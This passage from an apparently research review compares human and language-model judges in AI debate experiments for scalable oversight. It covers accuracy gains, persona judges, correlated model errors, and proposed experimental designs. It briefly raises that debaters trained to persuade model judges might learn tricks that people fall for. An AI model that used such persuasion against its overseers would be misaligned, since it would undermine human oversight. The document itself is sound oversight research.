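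The most similar pools are the Upwork freelancers in the two-turn experiment and the annotators hired by Khan and colleagues. Both groups started with about 30 paid workers from online platforms, and the researchers removed the weaker ones before the main experiment. The freelancers gained nothing from the arguments, while the annotators gained a great deal from debate. This suggests that the difference came more from the protocol than from the judges, although the selection rules also differed.

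The same accuracy can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with. Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues scored 88% after debates, which is far better than judging with no help but no better than reading the story. QuALITY's own readers, with unlimited time, answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. The freelancers who worked for Parrish and colleagues were much closer to the position of someone who had read the story. Without reading an argument, they were right on 81% of the questions they answered, so debate had less room to help.

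Changing the debaters can matter as much as changing the judges. Michael and colleagues' judges gained ten points in accuracy from debate between people, but they were two points less accurate in debates with GPT-4 than in consultancies with it. Khan and colleagues' annotators were less accurate when GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1 debated than when GPT-4 models did.

Rahman and colleagues come closest to varying only the human judges, since their two belief groups used the same protocols and debaters. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by five among sceptical ones. But the two groups were about equally accurate after debate, and the difference between their gains could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

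### Language models as a separate pool

Researchers can change the judge completely and leave the debate format alone by using a language model. Khan and colleagues did this in their main experiment, with models that date from 2023:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points | 28 points |
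| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points | 28 points |

Compared with no help, debate raised accuracy by the same amount for human and model judges. Its gain over consultancy was more than twice as large for the models, but only because consultancy raised their accuracy by just six points, compared with 18 for people. People were more accurate under every protocol, but choosing judges for debate by their gain over consultancy would favor the models.

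Khan and colleagues also adjust for judges' different starting points and ceilings by dividing a protocol's gain over no help by the gain the judge would get from reading the whole text. GPT-4-Turbo could score 92.5% with the full story, so debate gave it about 60% of the possible gain and consultancy about 13%. If the ceiling for people is 89%, their figures would be roughly 97% for debate and 62% for consultancy. These human figures are probably too high, because the researchers expected people to exceed 89% on their filtered questions.

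Human and model judges also responded differently to changes in the protocol. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate left human accuracy unchanged but lowered the accuracy of model judges. GPT-3.5 became less accurate with more rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Model judges were overconfident under every protocol, whereas people were underconfident after debates. A team that used model judges to choose the number of rounds or the amount of questioning could end up with settings that don't suit people.

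Some evidence suggests that different arguments work on human and model judges. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by how often they persuaded model judges, using the Elo system from chess. One version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and one version of GPT-3.5 scored −60, a gap at which the stronger debater should win about 69% of the time. When people judged debates between copies of each model, the two models produced very similar results. The researchers concluded that humans and models find different things persuasive. If so, a debater trained to persuade a model judge would learn some habits that don't work on people, and might never learn the tricks that people fall for.

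To make models judge more like particular people, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges in age, gender, education, politics, type of residence and beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, the persona judges were right 77% of the time when the debaters did not know the persona and 79% when they did. The human judges scored 70%, as did GPT-4o without a persona.

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but after debate they did not make its judgments more like those of the people it was imitating. Without a persona, it agreed with the human judge 68% of the time. Independent errors would have produced 58% agreement, so the two tended to make mistakes on the same claims. With a persona, GPT-4o's higher accuracy raised the agreement expected from independent errors to about 61%, but actual agreement fell to 66%. Error consistency, which is 0 when errors are independent,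 therefore fell from about 0.24 to 0.12. In consultancy, agreement rose from 52% to 65% with personas, so they may capture something about how people respond to a single adviser.

GPT-4o was also the debater in that experiment, so there was little or no gap in knowledge between the judge and the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting a model judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal concluded in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also found that the judge needs a minimum level of capability, so a useful judge seems to be able to follow the argument but know less than the debaters.

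In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the model judges often answered correctly before reading a debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read one. GPT-5.2, without any instruction about what to believe, rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Results for other models and settings were also mixed.

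Comparing these gains directly is misleading, because a judge who starts at 41% accuracy has far more room to improve. Debate removed 28% of the errors made by people and 37% of those made by GPT-5.2, but it increased Claude Sonnet 4's errors by 43%. Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence that judges differ than GPT-5.2's small gain. It also shows that two model judges can respond to debate in opposite ways even when they start from nearly the same accuracy.

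Panels of models are a poor substitute for a varied group of people because, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found, models tend to make the same mistakes. When Khan and colleagues took repeated votes from GPT-4-Turbo on the same debates, the majority vote made 19% fewer errors than a single vote, and using more than three votes did not help further. Pooling human judgements helped much more, though this may be partly because the people read different debates on the same question. Carro and colleagues found that no method of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy, regardless of the number of judges.

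### Separating the judges from the protocol

None of the experiments covered here gave the same debates to human judges with and without expertise in the subject. Recchia and colleagues recorded professional experience in medicine and law in their second experiment and found no significant effect on performance. But that experiment had no debate, and only 16 people had medical experience and 10 had legal experience. The analysis also pooled all 48 questions, of which only 12 were about surgery and 24 about law, so a surgeon's advantage on the surgical questions could have been lost in the average.

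A direct test would use one set of finished transcripts from debates and consultancies on the same questions. Researchers would recruit judges from several pools, such as crowdworkers, screened annotators and competitive debaters, and randomly assign each judge's questions to debate, consultancy or no arguments. All judges would get the same instructions, practice and pay. Because all the pools would read the same transcripts, a difference in their gains could not come from better debaters or easier questions. Judges could not question the debaters or consultants, but in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, letting judges ask questions made no difference to human accuracy.

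Judges' access to the source should vary independently of their pool. Half of the judges in each pool could have five minutes with the passage, as in the two-turn experiment, and the other half could see only quotations from it. If debate helped every pool when judges saw only quotations but no pool when they had the passage, the disagreement between the early and later QuALITY experiments would come from the protocol. If debate helped the pool of debaters in both conditions and the crowdworkers in neither, the disagreement would come from the judges.

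The effect of judge selection also needs testing, because each team removed people by its own rule. The simplest way is to let everyone finish the experiment and apply the selection rules afterwards. Researchers could then check whether keeping the most accurate half of the judges, or those who agree most with the others, changes the measured gain from debate. They would need to apply the rules to practice questions, because selecting judges by their scores on the main questions would inflate those scores.

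To test how judges' expertise affects the gains from debate, researchers could ask surgeons and lawyers to judge debates about both surgery and law. Each group would be experts on one subject and novices on the other, so a general difference in intelligence or diligence between the professions would cancel out. The questions would have to be too hard for the experts to answer from memory, which researchers could check by recording every judge's answer before the debate.

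Such an experiment would need many verdicts, because the difference between two gains combines the sampling error of four accuracy figures. If accuracies were around 80%, an experiment with two judge pools and two protocols would need about 500 verdicts in each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the gains. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 2,000 in each. Repeated verdicts from the same judges and on the same transcripts are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

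A cheaper first step would be to have a new pool of judges read the transcripts of human debates that Michael and colleagues released, with the original judges' comments removed. Each transcript would then have verdicts from two kinds of judge. However, the original judges chose when each debate ended, so the new judges would sometimes have to decide before they were ready.
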